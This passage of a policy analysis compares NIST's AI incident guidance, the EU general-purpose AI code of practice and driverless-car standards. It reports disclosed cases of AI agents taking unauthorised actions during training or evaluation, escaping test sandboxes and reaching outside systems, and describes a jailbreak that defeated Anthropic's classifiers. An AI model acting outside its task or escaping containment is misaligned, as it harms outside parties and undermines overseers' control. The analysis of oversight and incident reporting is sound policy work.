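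The rule also left NIST plenty of discretion. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, told Miller that many groups had asked for a category on jobs and the workplace and that NIST had ignored them. Lack of evidence alone can't easily explain that choice, because NIST included the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons, and in 2024 the case for worrying about that risk also rested largely on tests and expert judgement. Still, Newman thought the final text was clearer than the draft, and she was pleased that NIST had added threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance who might misuse a system and how.

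On the same day, NIST released a guide to secure software development that dealt with the lack of AI data in another way. NIST took many of the guide's practices from established cybersecurity guidance, including work by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and adapted them to AI. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face praised NIST for adapting proven methods. Their success in ordinary software doesn't guarantee that they work as well for AI, but it is better evidence than a committee's guess. NIST took the same approach to AI agents two years later.

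### The instruction to remove topics

President Trump revoked the Biden order that had required the Profile on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not withdraw the Profile. The framework itself rests on an act of Congress, which a president can't repeal.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that NIST revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

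It is unclear how much text the instruction covers. In the framework, NIST asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, and to assess the environmental impact of training models. The Profile has whole categories on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias, but the instruction mentions only the framework. NIST would have to decide whether to revise the Profile too, and whether a passage on bias counts as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing a line about the make-up of a risk team would change little in practice. If NIST also removed the advice to test for bias, developers would lose guidance on a harm they can measure.

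The White House justified the change on principle, saying that government policy should not interfere with free speech and that the AI the government buys should reflect the truth rather than "social engineering agendas". It cited no new evidence, such as a study showing that NIST had overestimated these risks or that companies had built worse systems by considering them.

The principle has some merit, particularly for misinformation, which nobody can measure without first deciding what is true. A company that hopes for government contracts may treat NIST's suggestions as orders and make its model refuse to express lawful but unpopular opinions. An elected president also has a better claim to settle political questions than NIST's staff or the organisations that had the time and money to comment on its drafts. Supporters could add that workforce diversity and climate policy are only loosely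 related to whether an AI system works safely, and that a shorter framework would be easier to use.

But the instruction removes whole subjects, regardless of how strong the evidence is for particular harms within them. NIST's own tests of face recognition in 2019 found that many algorithms produced false matches far more often for some demographic groups than for others. Police who ignore this can arrest the wrong person. An AI system that sends residents a false evacuation notice is spreading misinformation, which is dangerous whatever one thinks about online speech. Data centres' energy use can also be measured, however much weight a company gives it.

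Another problem is that the White House decided the main changes in advance, so NIST could ask the public only how to word them. A later president could also restore the removed topics with another instruction. Companies that have written the framework into contracts, or that rely on state laws that name it, would then have to follow a text that changes with elections.

The case for removing general statements about diversity therefore looks stronger than the case for removing references to bias in a system's results. A revision based on evidence would have treated the two separately.

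The Action Plan set no deadline for the revision. In early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, NIST's list of AI news included several other reports and drafts but no new edition of the framework, so version 1.0 appears to be current. NIST may be working on an unannounced revision. The wait has already lasted almost as long as it took to draft the original, though deleting references should be much quicker than writing a framework.

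There is no sign that lawsuits or insurers influenced the instruction. NIST itself faces little risk in court, because the federal government is largely immune from claims over such policy choices.

### New names and unfinished drafts

The administration renamed NIST's AI bodies much sooner than it changed the framework. Under Biden, NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and wrote guidance for their developers. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the new name would keep the word "safety" and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities.

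Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

Some supporters of AI safety work thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, including the advocacy group for which MacKenzie wrote *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. There is reason to think so, since the centre stayed inside NIST and still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. But its stated priorities moved closer to those of industry. A NIST (2025) slide described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. NIST's *Center for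 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists among the centre's duties assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

The same page commits the centre to focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote under the previous president, has a similar evidence rule. The similarity is a reason to be careful with such rules, because officials still have to choose which demonstrable risks they care about. The centre's examples omit harmful bias, which is at least as easy to demonstrate as an AI-assisted biological attack.

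NIST's consortium of outside organisations kept "safety" in its name for almost another year. It began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to more than 280, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope to AI measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to another recommendation in the Action Plan. Existing members kept their places, but MeriTalk reported that they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

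One of the six task groups in the new consortium deals with bias effects and other limitations of generative AI. So NIST was still organising work under the name "bias" after the White House had asked it to remove references to diversity.

The names changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. "Super intelligence" in the title of a NIST document therefore does not indicate how capable a system is. The order does not require agencies to alter historical documents, according to its text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

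| Date of change | Institute | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Names in early 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No change |
| May 2026 | No change | NIST AI Consortium |
| By October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST SI Consortium |

The change of government had more effect on NIST's unfinished guidance. In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute published a draft, AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people would use powerful models to cause deliberate harm. It proposed seven steps for developers, from anticipating misuse to reporting openly on what they had done. The institute issued a second draft in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. NIST has apparently never published a final version.

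The AI 800 series continued under the new names. NIST has since released AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating *uplift*, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do something. Measuring misuse risk was one of the seven steps in AI 800-1, so the draft continues part of that work. But the newer documents mostly cover measuring AI systems, whereas AI 800-1 also advised developers on what to do before releasing one.

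### The workshop of May 2026

NIST's work on incidents also began with the Action Plan, which called for NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, response frameworks and best practices that incident teams use. NIST held a public workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, nearly ten months after the Plan. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and civil society took part.

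Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, gave the keynote on risks, responses and gaps, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Presentations from industry and civil society followed, and participants then split into groups to discuss what worked in existing guidance and what did not. One set of NIST slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a government body.

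NIST first proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories and planned a separate workstream for each. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) puts attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, in one category. The other covers harm from the use or failure of AI, including criminal misuse, encouragement of users' delusions and breakdowns in critical infrastructure.

NIST was not yet sure what the new guidance should contain. Raunak and Cihon asked participants whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, their colleague Nelson (2026) asked which example incidents would justify changing NIST's incident-response guide.

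In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In each, an AI agent took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party, including an Australian government health portal.

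### Ten practices for agents that act outside their task

On 16 October NIST published ten voluntary practices with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It groups the practices into five stages, from preparing for an incident to reporting it.

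They also defined a new term, *SI control incident*, as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. For example, if a company asks an agent to test a copy of a payment system and the agent makes a real payment on its own initiative, that could be a control incident. A payment that a criminal tricks the agent into making is not one, because the agencies treat actions directed by an attacker as instructed. A *near-miss* is an event that falls short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

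NIST had started on incident guidance before the summer's disclosures, so the practices do not seem to be simply a response to them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that the practices followed several companies' admissions that models had escaped test environments, but the agencies' introduction names no company or incident. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the document as progress on the Action Plan and credited established cybersecurity frameworks and its own centre's experience of testing advanced models.

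The incidents more likely determined which guidance came first and how quickly. In May, NIST had planned one workstream on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction in general. Five months later, it had finished a document about a narrow kind of malfunction that occurs during training and testing and that companies had been disclosing since July.

NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, indirectly supports this reading. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on 2 November, more than two weeks after the practices came out, but MeriTalk describes a roadmap in the report that lists voluntary principles for such incidents as future work. NIST staff probably wrote the roadmap before the practices came out and did not update it, which would mean that NIST issued the practices earlier than the programme had planned.

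The speed of the release limited consultation. The agencies do not appear to have published a draft or invited public comments before releasing version 1.0. Feedback came from Task Group 8, the part of NIST's consortium that covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. That group was not among the six that NIST announced in May, and IR 8621 describes it as still to be convened, so it can't have had long to consider the text.

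MeriTalk's account of the plans for Task Group 8 suggests that its members were likely to be organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations know how their tests work and which advice they could follow, but some may also have been responsible for the incidents. FedScoop noted in May that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders have little chance of finding out what each member asked for. The May workshop was open to a much wider group, but its participants discussed incident management in general and had no draft of the practices to criticise.

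The Mitiga executive argues that the agencies forgot the victims. None of the affected organisations on his list was training or evaluating an agent at the time of the incident, so none belonged to the document's main audience. His company sells security services to such organisations, so he has an interest in the point, but it is fair. The agencies ask developers to notify affected parties and set up channels for their reports, but they offer much less guidance to a government office that finds somebody else's agent in its system and doesn't know whom to call.

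Earlier federal guidance does not fill that gap. On 1 May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice for organisations that adopt AI agents, but many of the summer's victims had not adopted the agent that reached them.

Notification was also slow over the summer. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of its portal. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The agencies ask companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, which still allows a company to take weeks.

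The roughly 30 disclosures behind the practices are enough to establish that agents act outside their tasks and can affect outsiders. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of training and test runs in which it could have happened. The count also depends on what companies noticed and chose to disclose, and the Mitiga executive's tally is over 80. Nobody can yet know how much the practices reduce the risk, because no developer has followed them for long.

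The agencies expect new technical solutions to change how developers carry out the practices, and they list incident severity scores under future work. For now, they advise each company to set its own scoring criteria. One company may therefore rate an event as serious while another rates the same event as minor, which would make their reports hard to compare.

### Legal weight without legal force

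No law requires companies to follow the practices. Frances Green, a lawyer and member of a task force in NIST's consortium, stresses in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* that the agencies expressly did not offer them as legal or compliance guidance. She still expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

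Suppose an agent under test damages a logistics company's booking system, and the company sues the developer for negligence. Either side could cite the ten practices as evidence, as with other voluntary guidance. But a court would have little reason to blame a developer for not following them in July 2026, three months before they existed, although much of the cybersecurity guidance behind them was already public.

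The definition of a near-miss may create a difficulty because negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. If a developer records a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of an incident in March and that incident happens in June, the claimant can use the record as evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. Green advises companies to consider conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction so that legal privilege can keep the reports out of court.

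Her advice is sensible for the company, but it works against one purpose of the guidance. The agencies want companies to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA so that other developers can learn from them. A company worried about liability will be inclined to share less, or to let its lawyers remove the most useful details, which could weaken the record NIST needs for its next revision.

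Congress could reduce this problem by making some reporting compulsory. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes another bill, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in September. It would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no power to regulate, but it could ask about incidents that a company had preferred not to describe.

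### The slower update of SP 800-61

The practices draw on an older NIST document, Special Publication 800-61, which advises organisations on handling cybersecurity incidents. Nelson traces it to a predecessor from 1991. NIST published the first edition of SP 800-61 in 2004, Revision 1 in 2008, Revision 2 in August 2012 and Revision 3 in April 2025.

Revision 2 was therefore in force for more than twelve years, while ransomware grew into a major criminal business and companies moved much of their computing to the cloud. NIST's *Incident Response* dates the draft of its replacement, Revision 3, to 3 April 2024 and the final version to 3 April 2025. Nelson (2024) told a mailing list of digital forensics researchers that the public could comment on the draft until 20 May 2024. Like the October practices, Revision 3 is voluntary outside government (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident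 Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*).

NIST now plans to update the guide again. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part A would extend what the guide already does, since SP 800-61 is for the security teams that respond to incidents such as the theft of a model from a company's servers.

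Part B would be harder to write. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may run on secure servers, and the security team may lack the authority and training to deal with it. Workshop participants wanted clearer responsibilities among the companies that build, sell and use an AI system. They also wanted contracts to require notice of incidents and access to evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. One unresolved question is how long to keep users' prompts and the model's answers, which investigators need but which may contain sensitive information.

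NIST intends to look for further gaps through exercises, feedback and real incidents. It also plans a "community of interest" in which organisations can exchange lessons. This would base later changes on experience more directly than ISO's scheduled reviews do, if companies are willing to describe what went wrong.

The roadmap sets no deadlines. If NIST published a draft in early 2027 and took as long to finalize it as it did Revision 3, the update would be ready in early 2028.

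## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: acting on incomplete evidence

The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, 15 months before NIST and its partners wrote their practices for AI agents. The code covered loss of control over AI models at a time when the evidence came mostly from laboratory tests. By the time NIST and its partners wrote their practices, companies had disclosed a series of incidents.

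General-purpose models, such as GPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks. Two chapters of the code, on transparency and copyright, apply to every company that provides such a model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with *systemic risk*. The AI Act uses this term for risks of widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that are specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

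*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes the precautionary principle in its introduction. The principle calls for acting against a possible harm before anyone has established how likely or large it is. The drafters thought it mattered most where scientific data are too limited for a full assessment, and they wanted companies to extrapolate from trends in AI research and adoption when looking for risks. NIST's Generative AI Profile, by contrast, had covered only risks with existing evidence.

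### Thirteen drafters and three drafts

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the code. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio (a pioneer of deep learning) and Marietje Schaake (a former member of the European Parliament) as chairs. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts did not need a consensus or a two-thirds majority from the stakeholders, so they could reject an objection and continue, which is much harder for a committee like JTC 21.

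The experts wrote the code in about nine months. They began in October 2024 and released drafts in November, December and March. They finished ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, but three weeks before the legal duties began to apply. Because the process was quick, they had too little time at the start to work out detailed proposals and left many of them for later drafts.

Companies can use the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Signing the code still gives companies less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because only the standard creates a presumption of conformity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose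 models.

A company that refuses to sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that such a company should explain how its measures compare with those in the code and may receive more requests for information. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies therefore had good reasons to sign the code and to argue over its wording beforehand.

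*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

### The list of risks

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) proposed stricter measures for both "uncertain risks of severe harm" and risks already known to be significant. The draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

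The final chapter has four *specified* risks, which every signatory must assess:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

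The code still treats automated AI research as one possible route to loss of control, but discrimination is no longer on the mandatory list of risks. The digital-rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's recitals name discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of risk, yet the third draft included neither among its selected risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the drafters had "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft.

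The drafters partly addressed this criticism in the final text. Signatories must compile a list of other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment. They then decide which of these risks their model poses. A company must assess whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, but it can consider discrimination and conclude that the risk is not systemic.

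The best argument for treating discrimination and loss of control differently is the legal definition of systemic risk. Under that definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even a small, old model can discriminate. But this distinction has little to do with the strength of the evidence. By 2025, researchers had documented far more discrimination by AI systems than loss of control over them.

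Some companies wanted an even shorter list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry filing in the German parliament's lobby register, called for manipulation to become an optional consideration, but the drafters kept it on the list. The filing argued that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product, so testers can't measure it well in the model alone. The Act also already bans some manipulative systems.

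### External evaluation

The dispute over outside testing was sharper. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) required companies to obtain independent external risk assessments before releasing a model, unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology trade bodies called these assessments "burdensome".

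The industry filing contains a more careful version of the complaint. The Act allows companies to choose between internal and external testing. The science of evaluation is young, few outsiders are qualified to do it, and nobody has established how to tell a valid test from a poor one. Compulsory external assessment might therefore use up scarce staff without making anyone safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered external assessment critical for meaningful scrutiny and was pleased that the third draft had made it harder to avoid.

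In the final text, a company must still have its model externally evaluated unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The third draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model, but the final chapter requires only the tests. An outside evaluator may find that a model can break into a poorly defended network, but the company judges whether that makes the model too dangerous to release. The reference model can also be one that was on the market before the code came out and that nobody assessed under it, if the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

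The filing's other requests had mixed results.

| Subject | Third draft | Industry filing | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Make it optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| Harmful manipulation | On the mandatory list | Make it an optional consideration | On the mandatory list |
| Near misses | Companies track and report them | Make reporting voluntary | Companies report them only as part of patterns connected to a serious incident |
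| Evaluators' qualifications | Detailed, such as a PhD | Remove the requirements | Examples only, and work experience can replace a degree |
| Adequacy assessment for each model | Due four weeks after the company notifies the authorities | Remove it | Companies assess their whole framework at least once a year |

Companies with this view lost on the two most important points and made progress on the other three. Hundreds of other organisations also commented, so this pattern does not establish that any one of them caused a change.

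### Safety margins without numbers

Under the third draft, a company would compare its analysis of a risk with criteria it had set in advance and use the comparison to "inform" its decision about releasing the model. The final commitment requires companies to base the decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and allows them to proceed only if it is.

To decide what is acceptable, a company defines *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of capability. Suppose it sets a tier at the point where a model helps beginners complete half the steps needed to produce a dangerous virus, and its new model gets them through 45%. The model is below the tier, but the testers may have missed a better way of prompting it, the model may improve after release, and users may find a way around its safeguards. The company must leave a safety margin that accounts for all three possibilities.

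Nobody has specified how large the margin should be. The chapter requires only that it be "appropriate", so one company could release this model and another could hold it back, and both could claim to follow the code. The drafters had planned to add key performance indicators, which might have produced firmer numbers, but dropped them in the third draft. Any particular figure would be hard to defend. Engineers can choose a safety factor for a steel beam because they have broken many beams, but nobody has comparable data on how test scores relate to attacks.

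### How the code keeps up with new models

The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The experts who wrote the safety chapter had suggested a two-year cycle. In their closing statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also wanted a way to make emergency updates take effect immediately in rare cases. The Commission has said only that it may propose a streamlined process.

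A new version of the code binds only the companies that sign it, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, which gives the largest developers some leverage over a revision. If the AI Office proposed a much stricter text, the code could be better but have fewer signatories.

The drafters reduced the need for formal revisions by referring to the *state of the art*, which they defined as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Companies must run model evaluations that are at least state of the art. If researchers invent a better way to uncover hidden abilities, signatories may have to adopt it without any change to the code, whereas an ISO committee that had named a particular test would have to amend its standard. The disadvantage is that there is no official list of state-of-the-art methods, so a company and the AI Office can disagree about what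 qualifies after the model is already on sale.

Companies must also revise their own *safety frameworks*, which explain how they assess risks and what they will do at each risk tier. They must reassess each framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss can provide those grounds, even if it involved a competitor's similar model. Companies must record each update and the reasons for it in a changelog, and send the full text to the AI Office within five business days. For their most capable models, they generally also update a separate risk report every six months.

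The code ties review to experience much more closely than ISO's rules do. The incidents of summer 2026 were the kind that should have led signatories to re-examine their frameworks.

The AI Office has been interpreting the code through a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have changed the text. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office explained that companies can include data on how people actually use a model in their monitoring after release, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk, with a checklist for companies.

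Interpreting the code is faster than revising it, but the companies in the taskforce are the ones that have to follow the result, and the wider group that commented on the drafts has no equivalent role. The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

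### OpenAI's exception for competitors

At the July meeting the AI Office also discussed *marginal-risk clauses*, which let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, because the company's own model would then add little danger.

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, while the code's drafters were working on their final text. In version 2, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The company promised to check first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

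The reasoning is sound up to a point, since criminals who can download an unprotected model that writes excellent malware have little need to break the protections on ChatGPT. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the least careful company effectively sets the level of safety for the others. Developers are also judging how dangerous a competitor's model is when they would profit from releasing their own.

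The AI Office took a restrictive view of these clauses. Digital Magazin reports that companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules on evidence and procedure. This fits the wording of the code, which makes a release depend on whether the risks from the company's own model are acceptable. OpenAI's promises partly meet those conditions. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, that the company had outlined how its safety work matched the code.

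In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its framework and chose to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Three months later, the code included harmful manipulation among its four specified risks. OpenAI still signed the code, so it has to assess that risk.

### How much evidence is enough

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks. In the 2026 edition, he and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

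The code's provision on loss of control is a good test of acting on incomplete evidence, because more evidence has since arrived. The drafters acted early, and about a year later developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. Those agents had not permanently escaped human control, but the incidents made the risk much harder to dismiss. Acting early did not prevent them, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the code and its security measures already included isolating models in *sandboxes*, closed environments for running them safely. The drafters seem to have been right about the danger but too optimistic about how well companies would contain it.

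In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should be guided by evidence and should also speed up its production. They favour testing before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency and copyright.

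Their argument helps answer the industry's case against compulsory external evaluation, because if the science is immature, more independent testing is one way to improve it. The code supports such testing by giving some evaluators free access to models after release and forbidding companies to retaliate against them for publishing their findings. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But companies send their full risk reports to the AI Office, and the public receives summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers may therefore be unable to see much of the new evidence they could use.

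Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more that opponents of regulation can use the demand for evidence to delay new rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did this by calling for more research. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, since companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A high threshold for evidence therefore favours inaction on risks that are new or hard to measure. They want governments to begin with rules that reveal risks.

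Harmful manipulation fits their argument closely. The industry filing called for removing it from the mandatory list partly because it is hard to measure, but companies have less reason to develop a measurement if they don't have to assess the risk. Companies also hold most of the conversations that researchers would need to study. Keeping manipulation on the list at least requires companies to assess it.

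The argument's weakness is that it sets no obvious limit on what a company should investigate. Almost any unmeasured harm might turn out to be serious, and a company that must investigate everything will investigate most of it badly. Casper and his co-authors have a better case for requiring companies to test and disclose than for requiring expensive safeguards against a particular danger. The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest, because both groups want governments to require more evidence from companies. They differ mainly over how much a government should do while it waits for that evidence.

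### Whether the safeguards reduce harm

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. If companies already use a measure, that is evidence that it is practical, but a measure can be ineffective even if every company uses it.

The best evidence concerns individual technical safeguards, such as the code's example of filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 artificial attempts to extract dangerous information from a model. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and within days one participant found a single method that worked on all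 eight test questions.

The code also suggests removing dangerous material from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons. Their models still lacked knowledge of the subject after the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million *tokens* (pieces of words) of related text. But the models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so this safeguard may offer little protection when a model can search the web.

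Both experiments measured only what a model would reveal. To cause injury, an attacker also needs materials, skill and time, and may have other sources of information. If no attack happens, it is hard to tell whether the filter prevented it. Even less evidence supports the code's organisational measures, such as external evaluation, safety margins and a separate executive for risk. No published study appears to compare harm from signatories' models with harm from those of other developers.

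Reports of serious incidents could eventually fill part of this gap. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A final report must include an analysis of the causes. OpenAI took far longer than any of these deadlines to notify Australia, but the deadlines start when a company learns of its model's involvement, and they require it to tell the authorities rather than the victim.

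The drafters tried to make companies less afraid of reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company in its dealings with the AI Office, but a claimant who obtained the report could probably still use it in court, just as they could use a developer's records of near misses.

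## Driverless-vehicle safety standards and their successive editions

Police, insurers and investigators record car crashes far more systematically than anyone records harm from chatbots, so the committees that write standards for driverless cars should have better evidence than the drafters of the EU's code had. Their standards are also older, and the best known has gone through four editions since 2014. Yet in its published reasons for the revisions, that standard's committee mostly cites confusing definitions and new technology, and never mentions a crash.

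The United States still has no binding rule on how well a driverless car must drive. Its road-safety regulator thought in 2020 that such a rule might be premature, and it began planning one only recently.

### Why the regulator held back in 2020

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers must by law certify that their new cars meet them. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked the public how the agency should oversee driverless cars. It did not propose a standard for them because the agency did not know enough to choose which aspect of driving to measure or what minimum level to require. A rule that measured the wrong thing could hold back better designs, miss more serious dangers and make people trust unsafe cars.

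NHTSA also had no vehicles to test. It usually buys them to check that a proposed rule works, but in 2020 no driverless cars were for sale in the United States.

The agency had regulated too early in the past. In the 1970s it required trucks with air brakes to stop without locking their wheels, and in much shorter distances than existing trucks could manage. Manufacturers had to design stronger brakes and add antilock computers, but the computers proved unreliable. The combination made drivers more likely to lose control, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. A federal appeals court struck down the requirements in 1978.

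NHTSA was more patient with electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids. It studied crash data first, and by the time it proposed a rule, manufacturers were installing the system in 29% of new cars. The rule was a success, but three manufacturers had offered the system by 1995, more than a decade before the proposal. People who bought cars without it in those years lacked its protection while the evidence accumulated.

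### Repeatable tests and rare situations

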